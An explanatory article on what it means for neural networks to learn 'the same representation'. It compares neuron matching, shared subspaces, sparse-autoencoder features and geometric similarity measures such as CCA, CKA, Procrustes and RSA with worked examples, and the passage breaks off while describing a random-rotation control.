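# What "the same representation" means: neurons, subspaces, features and geometry in claims of universality

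## Four claims behind the phrase "the same representation"

An artificial neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of neurons, which each compute one number from the numbers in the previous layer, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights. Researchers still often report that such networks have learned "the same" representation, or that what they learn is "universal". A universality claim can mean at least four things, and one can be true of two networks when another is false. It can mean that individual neurons match, that the networks span the same subspaces, that sparse dictionaries recover the same features, or that the relations between inputs are similar in both networks.

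Much of the vocabulary comes from three papers. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses its title to describe networks with similar individual features, or with groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) conjectures that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

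### Neurons, directions, subspaces and features

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and record the activity of one layer in each. This gives a matrix for each network, in which each row is the whole layer's response to one input and each column is one neuron's responses to all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this matrix.

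Suppose that four photographs show a dog, a car, a dog beside a car, and an empty street, and that three networks each have a layer of two neurons:

| Photograph | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 | C, neuron 1 | C, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

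In network A, neuron 1 responds to dogs and neuron 2 to cars. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. In network C, neuron 1 adds the dog and car signals and neuron 2 subtracts the car signal from the dog signal, both scaled by about 0.7.

The difference between A and B is trivial, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

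where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function), and $a_j$ holds the outgoing weights. Swapping neurons 7 and 12 together with their weights only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey this and many related symmetries. The random starting weights favour no position either, so neuron 7 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 7 in another. The first convolutional layer that Li and colleagues compared has 96 channels (a channel is one pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image, and it counts as one neuron here). Those 96 channels have about 10<sup>150</sup> possible orderings.

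Some layers allow more than reordering. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings. Applying an invertible linear map to the embeddings and undoing it in the next set of weights produces an identical model with entirely different axes. The paper calls the basis of such a layer non-privileged. Its other example is a transformer's residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer reads and adds to. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom and makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Failing to match neurons between two models is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference in a residual stream than in a convolutional layer.

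A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Network C has no dog neuron, but it has a dog direction. The sum of 0.7 times neuron 1 and 0.7 times neuron 2 is about 1 for both photographs that contain a dog and 0 for the other two.

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions. In most comparisons between networks, it contains the response patterns that weighted sums of a layer's neurons can produce. Networks A, B and C have the same subspace because each can produce any combination of a dog response and a car response. Li and colleagues describe how two networks' subspaces might match even when their individual neurons cannot. One network might span a subspace of human faces with six filters and another with five, so a one-to-one matching would pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one.

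A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog, often as a direction across many neurons. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word is used for neurons, linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary and components of circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that raising or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used one that they admit is slightly circular, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. The circularity matters for claims of universality, because if a property must recur reliably to count as a feature, then features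 are universal partly by definition.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues described a case in the image classifier InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.3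 on each of its neighbours, and the network must filter out this interference or work despite it. Larger layers have more room because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

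A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that tries to pull such features apart. Researchers train it on the recorded activity $h$ of one layer. In the simplest version, which *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) sets out, it encodes and decodes that activity as follows:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

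The encoder turns $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, with ReLU setting the negative ones to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each of which is a direction in the layer. Training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity in $z$, which favours reconstructions that use few active entries. The columns form a dictionary, and each entry of $z$, called a latent, is a candidate feature. Given enough varied photographs, an SAE trained on network C should ideally have one latent for dogs and one for cars, although neither neuron of C separates them. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable latents even without superposition, so finding such latents does not prove superposition.

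### What each claim asserts, and what would count against it

The neuron claim holds if one network's neurons can be permuted so that each one and its counterpart in the other network respond alike to the same inputs. Networks A and B satisfy it, but A and C do not. If a neuron's closest match still responds quite differently, that is evidence against the claim. Close matches also need checking, because Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated while being different features. Ordinary photographs of dogs might not reveal the difference, but photographs of fur coats would.

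The subspace claim requires only that weighted sums of each network's neurons reproduce the other network's response patterns. All three networks in the table pass. The claim fails if one network produces a pattern that no weighted sum of the other's neurons can match on inputs that weren't used to fit the weights. Testing on new inputs is necessary because, with enough neurons, one can fit weights to almost any pattern over a small set of photographs.

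Testing the feature claim takes an extra step because researchers must first find the features. In the version that uses SAEs, they train one on each network and search for pairs of latents that are active on the same inputs. The search is necessary because the order of latents is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. A dog latent in one dictionary with no counterpart in the other would count against the claim, but the SAE may be responsible for the mismatch. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of SAEs, which means that two dictionaries trained on the same network can disagree. A mismatch between networks is hard to interpret without measuring that disagreement as a control.

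The geometry claim concerns the rows of the matrix: do inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other? Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs,

$$K(x_i,x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the layer's response to input $x_i$ and the brackets denote the inner product. No neuron needs a partner here, and the two networks need not even receive the same kind of input, provided that the inputs come in pairs, such as an image and its caption. Pairs of inputs that are neighbours in one network and far apart in the other count against the claim.

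Two networks' neurons can match well without this last kind of agreement. If network A's dog neuron responded ten times as strongly, each neuron would still correlate perfectly with its original, and the subspace would be unchanged. But the photograph of the dog and the car, which was equally far from the dog photograph and the car photograph, would now be ten times as far from the car photograph as from the dog photograph.

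### Evidence from several levels, cited together

Papers often don't distinguish between these claims. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) offer universal phenomena as one of five signs that such a theory is emerging. In their passage on representations, they cite work that found similarity across random initialisations, widths, architectures, training objectives and modalities (vision and language). Some of the cited studies used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned layer and tests whether the hybrid still performs well. Others compared relations among inputs, as Huh and colleagues did. In the same passage, Simon, Kunin and colleagues add that the similarity can extend to individual neurons, citing Li and colleagues among others. *What, Where, and How* (2026),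 a study of models that process computer code, likewise puts recurring neurons, the Platonic hypothesis and similarity between feature spaces under one heading, "Universality".

Such lists omit the level at which each study asserts sameness, its grain, so the results can look contradictory. For example, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) rejects individual neurons as a basis for comparison because they "lack a canonical correspondence across models", while other studies report matching neurons. Both can be true, because a neuron's number doesn't identify its counterpart in another model, but a search may still find good matches for some neurons.

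Simon and colleagues caution that apparent convergence "depends crucially on the chosen comparison metric". One of the ten open problems they list for the field is in what sense differently trained models learn similar representations. Barez and colleagues are more doubtful. They distinguish weak universality, in which networks implement similar algorithms, possibly with different representations, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They say the support for the strong version comes mostly from similarity metrics, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

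A similarity measure scores how alike two representations of the same inputs are. The choice of measure matters because each one ignores some differences between representations. The changes that don't affect a measure's score are its invariance. In the example, correlating neuron 1 with neuron 1 and neuron 2 with neuron 2 gives networks A and B a score of 0, but the score rises to 1 if the neurons can be reordered first. For A and C, the best reordering gives a correlation of only about 0.7, but a measure that also ignores rotations gives a score of 1. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) builds invariance to rotation into the universality claim itself. It objects that the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues "lacks operational specification" and proposes that two networks learn the same features if some rotation aligns their feature directions. By that standard, A and C have learned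 the same features, even though no neuron in C responds the way any neuron in A does.

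## How the permitted transformation decides the answer

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* treats a rotation as a harmless difference between representations. More generally, researchers can choose a set of permitted transformations and count two representations as the same if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. According to Klabunde and colleagues, a similarity measure should then give a perfect score to every such pair and a worse score to every other pair. The set therefore has to be chosen before the measure, and it determines what a perfect score means.

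### Four sets of permitted transformations

Write the two representations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, and suppose that $Y = XT$. Claims of sameness differ in which matrices $T$ they permit:

| Permitted transformation | Form of $T$ | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | a single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | each neuron's responses |
| Permutation with rescaling | a single positive number in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | each neuron's responses, up to a factor |
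| Rotation | $T^\top T = I$ | distances and angles between inputs |
| Invertible linear map | any invertible matrix | the subspace |

Every permutation is also a rotation, as Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance*, and everything in the table is an invertible linear map. But neither rotation nor rescaling includes the other. A 45-degree rotation mixes two neurons, which rescaling can't do, and stretching a single neuron changes the distances between inputs, which rotation preserves. Permitting both means permitting every invertible linear map, the last row of the table. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) derive this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* from the singular value decomposition, which breaks any invertible matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. Any measure unaffected by rotations and by the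 scale of individual neurons is therefore unaffected by every invertible linear map.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use separate terms for the ends of this range in *Contravariance Theory*. They call agreement up to a linear map and a constant offset "weak alignment", and agreement up to permutation and rescaling "strong alignment".

Most measures also remove offsets by subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs, a step called centring. The formulas below assume that $X$ and $Y$ are centred.

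### Measures that align the neurons

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, turn the recipe into a distance. For a set $G$ of permitted transformations, they take the smallest difference that remains after the best one:

$$d_G(X,Y) = \min_{T \in G} \lVert X - YT \rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They require $G$ to be a group, which means that it contains the option of changing nothing, that any two of its transformations in a row make a third, and that each can be undone by another. Without that last property, $X$ could count as the same as $Y$ while $Y$ did not count as the same as $X$. They also require that the transformations preserve lengths, so $G$ can contain all rotations or only some of them, such as the permutations.

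With all rotations permitted, the result is the Procrustes distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form gives the answer without a search over rotations, and it also works when the two networks have different numbers of neurons.

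One-to-one correlation matching permits only reordering, but scores each pair of neurons by correlation:

$$s_{\mathrm{match}}(X,Y) = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathrm{corr}\big(x_j,\, y_{\pi(j)}\big),$$

where $x_j$ is the column of responses of neuron $j$, $p$ is the number of neurons and $\pi$ is a permutation. A correlation does not depend on the mean or the positive scale of either neuron, so a perfect score means equality up to permutation with rescaling (and offsets). Finding the best permutation is a standard assignment problem. Known algorithms solve it in time proportional to $p^3$, so the astronomical number of possible orderings is no obstacle. The two layers must have equally many neurons, a restriction that Khosla and Williams's soft matching removes.

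Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) permits any invertible linear map. It looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i), \qquad s_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i.$$

Applying a linear map to $X$ changes the weights needed to produce a given pattern, but not the set of patterns that weighted sums can produce, so the score stays the same. Some papers average the squares of the $\rho_i$ instead. Williams and colleagues show that CCA is closely related to Procrustes, because if each representation is first whitened, so that its neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best rotation between the whitened versions yields the average canonical correlation. Partial whitening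 gives a continuous range of measures between CCA and Procrustes.

A small example separates these measures. Networks D, E and F each have two neurons, and all three receive the same four inputs:

| Input | D, neuron 1 | D, neuron 2 | E, neuron 1 | E, neuron 2 | F, neuron 1 | F, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 5 |
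| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | −5 |

E is D rotated by 45 degrees. Neuron 1 of D correlates at 0.71 with both neurons of E. Neuron 2 of D correlates at −0.71 with neuron 1 of E and at 0.71 with neuron 2. The best matching therefore pairs the neurons in order, with an average correlation of 0.71. But rotating E back reproduces D, so the Procrustes distance is 0 and the CCA score is 1.

The matching score can fall much further in larger layers. If a layer has 64 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, some rotations make every new neuron correlate with every old one at either 0.125 or −0.125, while the Procrustes distance stays at 0.

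F is D with the second neuron multiplied by 5. Now each neuron in D correlates perfectly with its counterpart in F, so matching and CCA both give 1. The Procrustes distance is large, because no rotation can undo a stretch along one axis. The sums of squares are 4 for D and 52 for F, and the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are 2 and 10, so the distance is $\sqrt{4 + 52 - 24} \approx 5.66$. Part of that distance comes from F's larger overall size, but even when both representations are scaled to the same size, the best rotation leaves a cosine of 0.83 between them, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

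### Measures that compare relations among inputs

A different family of measures never aligns neurons. Each network first gets its own table of relations between inputs, and the measure compares the two tables. In linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the tables hold inner products, $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

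Kornblith and colleagues stress that comparing how the networks relate inputs gives the same number as summing the squared inner products between all pairs of neurons, one from each network. Rotating a layer or rescaling it as a whole leaves the score unchanged, but a linear map that stretches some directions more than others can change it. For D and F, the entries of $X^\top Y$ are 2 and 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the numerator is 104. The denominator is $\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{2504} \approx 141.5$, so CKA is about 0.73.

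Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, fills the tables with distances and compares only their order:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_S\big(\{d(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

In this formula $x_i$ is the row for input $i$, $d$ is a distance, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the definition of RSA fixes neither the distance nor the statistic. For D and F, the choice of distance alone can change RSA from 0 to 1. With Euclidean distance, inputs 1 and 2 are among the farthest pairs in D, at a distance of 2, but they are the closest pair in F, because every other pair has moved apart. Inputs 3 and 4 are among the farthest in both. The disagreement on the first pair cancels the agreement on the second, so RSA is exactly 0. Cosine distance depends only on the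 angle between inputs. Every input in this example lies along an axis, so stretching an axis changes none of the angles, and RSA is 1.

By default, RSA often uses correlation distance, which subtracts each input's mean across neurons. A rotation changes that mean, so Klabunde and colleagues list default RSA as not invariant to rotation, although authors often group it with measures that are.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) keeps even less of the table. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second, then for $n$ inputs

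$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Any change that preserves these sets leaves the score at 1, even if it alters larger distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that unrelated representations have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)$ rather than 0, so they calibrate raw scores against shuffled inputs.

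For D, E and F, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Changes ignored, besides neuron order | D and E | D and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation matching | scale of each neuron | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is perfect) | rotation | 0 | 5.66 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0.73 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0 |
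| RSA, cosine distance | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 1 |
| mKNN, Euclidean distance, *k* = 2 | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0.75 |

With four inputs and two neighbours, chance is 0.67, so the last entry is barely above it.

Two representations can also share nearest neighbours while differing in their overall arrangement. Suppose a neuron in one network gives six inputs the values 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and a neuron in another network gives them the values 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. The inputs form three tight pairs, and the second network swaps the positions of two of them. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k=1$ is 1. But the correlation between the two neurons is about 0.50, and linear CKA, which for single neurons is the square of the correlation, is about 0.25. With $k=2$, mKNN falls to 0.5, when chance is 0.4. A report of shared neighbourhoods therefore needs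 to state the size of the neighbourhood, since inputs can keep their close neighbours even when the clusters are arranged differently.

### Which exact matches imply which

In the next table, each row gives a sense in which we assume two representations match perfectly, and each column gives another sense in which they might match. "No" means that the second match does not follow from the first, though it may still hold. "Neighbours" means nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.

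| Exact match up to | Permutation | Permutation with rescaling | Rotation | Invertible linear map | Same neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Permutation with rescaling | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rotation | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Invertible linear map | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Same neighbours | no | no | no | no | yes |

The pair D and E provides the counterexamples in the rotation row, and the pair D and F provides those in the row above it. Together, the two pairs explain the linear-map row, because E and F are both obtained from D by linear maps. The six inputs in three pairs provide the counterexamples in the last row, at least for $k=1$.

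Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, observe that two representations have identical tables of Euclidean distances if and only if the Procrustes distance between them is 0. The claim that two networks share a geometry, in its strictest form, is therefore equivalent to the claim that a rotation aligns their representations.

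The table shows that these kinds of sameness can't all be ranked from strict to loose, with matched neurons at the strict end and matching neighbourhoods at the loose end. Neurons that match perfectly except for scale need not preserve neighbourhoods, and neither need a linear map. In D, input 2 is the farthest of the other three from input 1, but in F it is the nearest. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a similar stretch to show that the same holds for measures that use only the order of distances.

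In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured the effect in trained networks. He applied an invertible linear map to a hidden layer and its inverse to the next layer's weights, so that the predictions stayed the same. He then compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was about 0.72, or roughly eight neighbours in ten kept, both for a small network trained on handwritten digits and for a convolutional network trained on photographs. Neighbourhoods usually survived in part, but CCA would have given a perfect score despite the loss.

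Features have no row in the table because whether they match depends on a decomposition as well as on a transformation. For example, two networks might each represent dogs, cars and trees with two neurons, on inputs that contain one of the three at a time. Both respond to a dog with (1, 0) and to a car with (0, 1), but one responds to a tree with (−1, −1) and the other with (1, −1). The networks represent the same three features, active on the same inputs. But no linear map takes one network's responses to the other's, because a map that matches them on dogs and cars must be the identity, which doesn't match them on trees. Shared features therefore don't imply shared subspaces when there are more features than neurons.

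The converse is uncertain for another reason. If a linear map connects two representations exactly, applying it to the directions in a dictionary for one gives a dictionary for the other, with the same latents active on the same inputs. A sparse autoencoder may not find that dictionary, however. A rotation leaves its reconstruction errors unchanged, but a stretch makes errors along some directions add more to the loss, so training may favour different latents. A stretch also changes the angles between feature directions, as Cain shows, and therefore the apparent interference between features. A claim about features is therefore incomplete unless it states how they were extracted.

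### Misreading high and low scores

A high score from a permissive measure does not establish a strict match, though it is often read as one. For example, D and E have a CCA score of 1, yet no neuron in either has a counterpart in the other. A high CCA or CKA score therefore gives no evidence about individual neurons, even if the study reporting it describes the representations as "universal".

The opposite error is to read a low score from a strict measure as a difference in content. Weighted sums of E's neurons reproduce D exactly, so E lacks nothing that D represents, even though their matching score is only 0.71. A low CKA score can be misread in the same way. If one of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance is stretched without limit, CKA between the original and stretched versions falls towards 0.1, although every neuron still has a perfectly correlated partner and the subspace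 has not changed.

The implication table also applies only to perfect scores, which trained networks almost never reach. Below that level, measures can give very different scores even when they agree on what counts as a perfect match. Suppose two networks have 100 uncorrelated neurons each. They share one neuron, whose variance is 100 times that of any other, and the remaining 99 in each network are unrelated to anything in the other. Linear CKA is 0.99 despite this almost complete disagreement, because its formula squares the variances and so lets the shared neuron dominate. The mean canonical correlation is 0.01, since CCA counts all directions equally. The cosine after the best rotation is 0.50. Once overall scale is removed, CKA and this cosine ignore the same transformations, yet CKA is about twice as high. Harvey, Larsen and Williams found discrepancies of two to three times between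 the same two measures, and the bounds they derived become looser as the number of dimensions grows.

Whether that disagreement matters depends on what later layers use. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the scores through linear readouts, which are weighted sums of neurons fitted to some target. CKA is the normalised average agreement between two networks' best readouts over a broad range of random targets, with a penalty on large weights. That penalty favours strong directions, because reading out a weak one requires large weights. CCA is the same average with a penalty on the size of the readout's output instead, which removes that advantage. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse does not hold in general. Two networks whose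 readouts are similar on average can still disagree on a particular target.

Researchers disagree about which differences a similarity measure should ignore. Some argue that it should ignore every invertible linear map because the next layer can undo one. Kornblith and colleagues reply that some of these maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, so rescaling a direction can change what a network learns. They also trained two networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the directions of greatest variance were similar in both. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps discards this agreement.

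They also prove that measures that ignore linear maps become useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If the neurons' response patterns are varied enough, weighted sums of them can produce every possible pattern over those inputs. All such layers therefore span the same subspace, and the measure must give them all the same score, whether or not they have learned anything in common. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training sets have examples, so even the full training set would contain too few inputs to avoid the problem.

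Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure should ignore rotations and overall scale, but no broader class of transformations. But Khosla and Williams point out that many different sets of neuron responses produce the same geometry, so a measure that ignores rotations cannot test whether individual neurons recur. Ignoring rotations also makes little sense when the axes have meanings, as in the word embeddings that Klabunde and colleagues mention, where one axis might run from "dark" to "bright". I see no single correct invariance in these arguments, since each invariance suits a different claim.

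Choosing the right invariance also doesn't settle which inputs to use. If inputs 3 and 4 are removed from the small example, D and F become identical and no measure can distinguish them. Khaous and Wisniewski studied the choice of inputs using recordings of speech in fifteen languages. They compared 27 representations with the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which phoneticians can measure without using any of the models being tested. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. This was larger than the effect they wanted to measure, the 0.0545 advantage of pre-trained models over simple spectral features. By contrast, RSA, CKA and Procrustes agreed on the direction and rough size of that advantage once each was put on its own calibrated scale.

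## Matching individual neurons

To test whether individual neurons recur across networks, researchers run the same inputs through two networks and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They then need a rule for pairing the neurons and a baseline that shows how well arbitrary axes in activation space would match. Studies differ in both, which explains much of why some report that most neurons in a layer have a match and others report that almost none do.

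### Rules for choosing partners

One-to-one matching gives every neuron a partner of its own and maximises the average correlation. Semi-matching lets neurons share partners. Each neuron in $X$ takes its most correlated neuron in $Y$, even if another neuron has already taken it:

$$s_{\mathrm{semi}}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i=1}^{N_x}\max_{j}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j),$$

where $N_x$ is the number of neurons in $X$. This works for layers of different widths, but it favours wide ones. Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with three networks. $X$ and $Y$ have three neurons each, and no neuron in $X$ resembles any neuron in $Y$. $Z$ has six neurons, which copy all three from $X$ and all three from $Y$. The semi-matching score is 0 for $X$ and $Y$, but it is 1 for $X$ and $Z$ and also 1 for $Y$ and $Z$, because every neuron finds its copy. A wide enough network can look similar to everything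 in this way, and a reader might wrongly infer that $X$ and $Y$ resemble each other because both match $Z$ perfectly. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from $Z$, half the neurons have no counterpart in $X$, so the score is only 0.5.

Khosla and Williams's alternative, soft matching, can divide a neuron among several partners. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Each neuron in $X$ is like a warehouse that holds $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each neuron in $Y$ is like a warehouse that must receive $1/N_y$ of them. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the score is

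$$s_{\mathrm{soft}}(X,Y) = \max_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x},\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y}.$$

In the example, each neuron in $X$ holds a third of the goods, but its copy in $Z$ has room for only a sixth. The remaining sixth must go to an unrelated neuron, where it adds nothing to the score. The score is therefore 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 in both directions. When two layers have equal widths, the best plan need not divide any neuron, and the score equals the average correlation under one-to-one matching. A version that uses squared distances instead of correlations also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

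All these rules pick high values from a large table of correlations, which inflates the scores when there are few inputs. With 100 inputs and 4,096 candidate neurons that output only noise, the best correlation would typically be about 0.35. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) guards against this by choosing partners on one set of inputs and computing their correlations on another.

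### Four image classifiers

In the founding study, Li and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts. The networks closely followed AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, and learned to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated the channels of corresponding layers over every position in every validation image.

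In the first layer, semi-matching found partners with correlations from about 0.3 to nearly 1. One-to-one matching chose the same partner for most neurons, so the high correlations did not depend on reusing partners. Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse, as expected if the networks used different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

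Deeper layers matched less well:

| Layer | Channels | Neurons with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error of a linear map | Error under the heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.436 | 0.477 |

Even the cut-off of 0.5 is lenient, since at that correlation each neuron accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance.

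The last two columns come from an experiment on the neurons without good partners. Li and colleagues suspected that some of these neurons corresponded to several neurons in the other network, so they trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in the same layer of the other. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed most of them to zero. The map would have amounted to a matching if one weight per neuron had been enough, whereas needing nearly all the weights would have meant that the neurons were little more than arbitrary axes of a shared subspace.

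The first two layers fell between these extremes. With a suitable penalty, the map predicted each neuron in the first layer from an average of 4.7 neurons, with an error of 0.235. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5. In the other three layers, the map predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things in those layers or the map's training had failed.

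They then clustered the first-layer neurons of both networks by the weights that connected them in the map. Most of the smallest clusters contained one neuron from each network. Some larger clusters contained four neurons from each network, and the two sets of four spanned similar four-dimensional subspaces. A separate clustering, based on correlations, produced groups with unequal numbers of neurons from the two networks. In the second layer, for example, four neurons in one network and three in the other responded to green objects.

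Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but "the specific basis vectors learned are not" shared. The evidence for shared subspaces comes mainly from the first two layers, because the map failed in the others. The claim about basis vectors also has exceptions, since some neurons had nearly perfect partners. Li and colleagues therefore describe the code as a mixture, in which some neurons recur individually and others only as small groups.

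Similar neurons could still differ greatly in how strongly they activated, which correlation does not measure. One network's second-layer neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar neurons in two other networks averaged about 27.

### The random-rotation control

A high correlation between matched neurons does not by itself show that the networks share neurons. If two layers span the same subspace, even arbitrary axes in one will correlate somewhat with axes in the other. Networks D and E, for instance, differ by a 45-degree rotation but have a matching score of 0.71.

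To measure this effect, researchers multiply one network's responses by a random rotation matrix $Q$ and match the neurons again by the same rule. Only the excess,

$$s(X,Y) - s(X,YQ),$$

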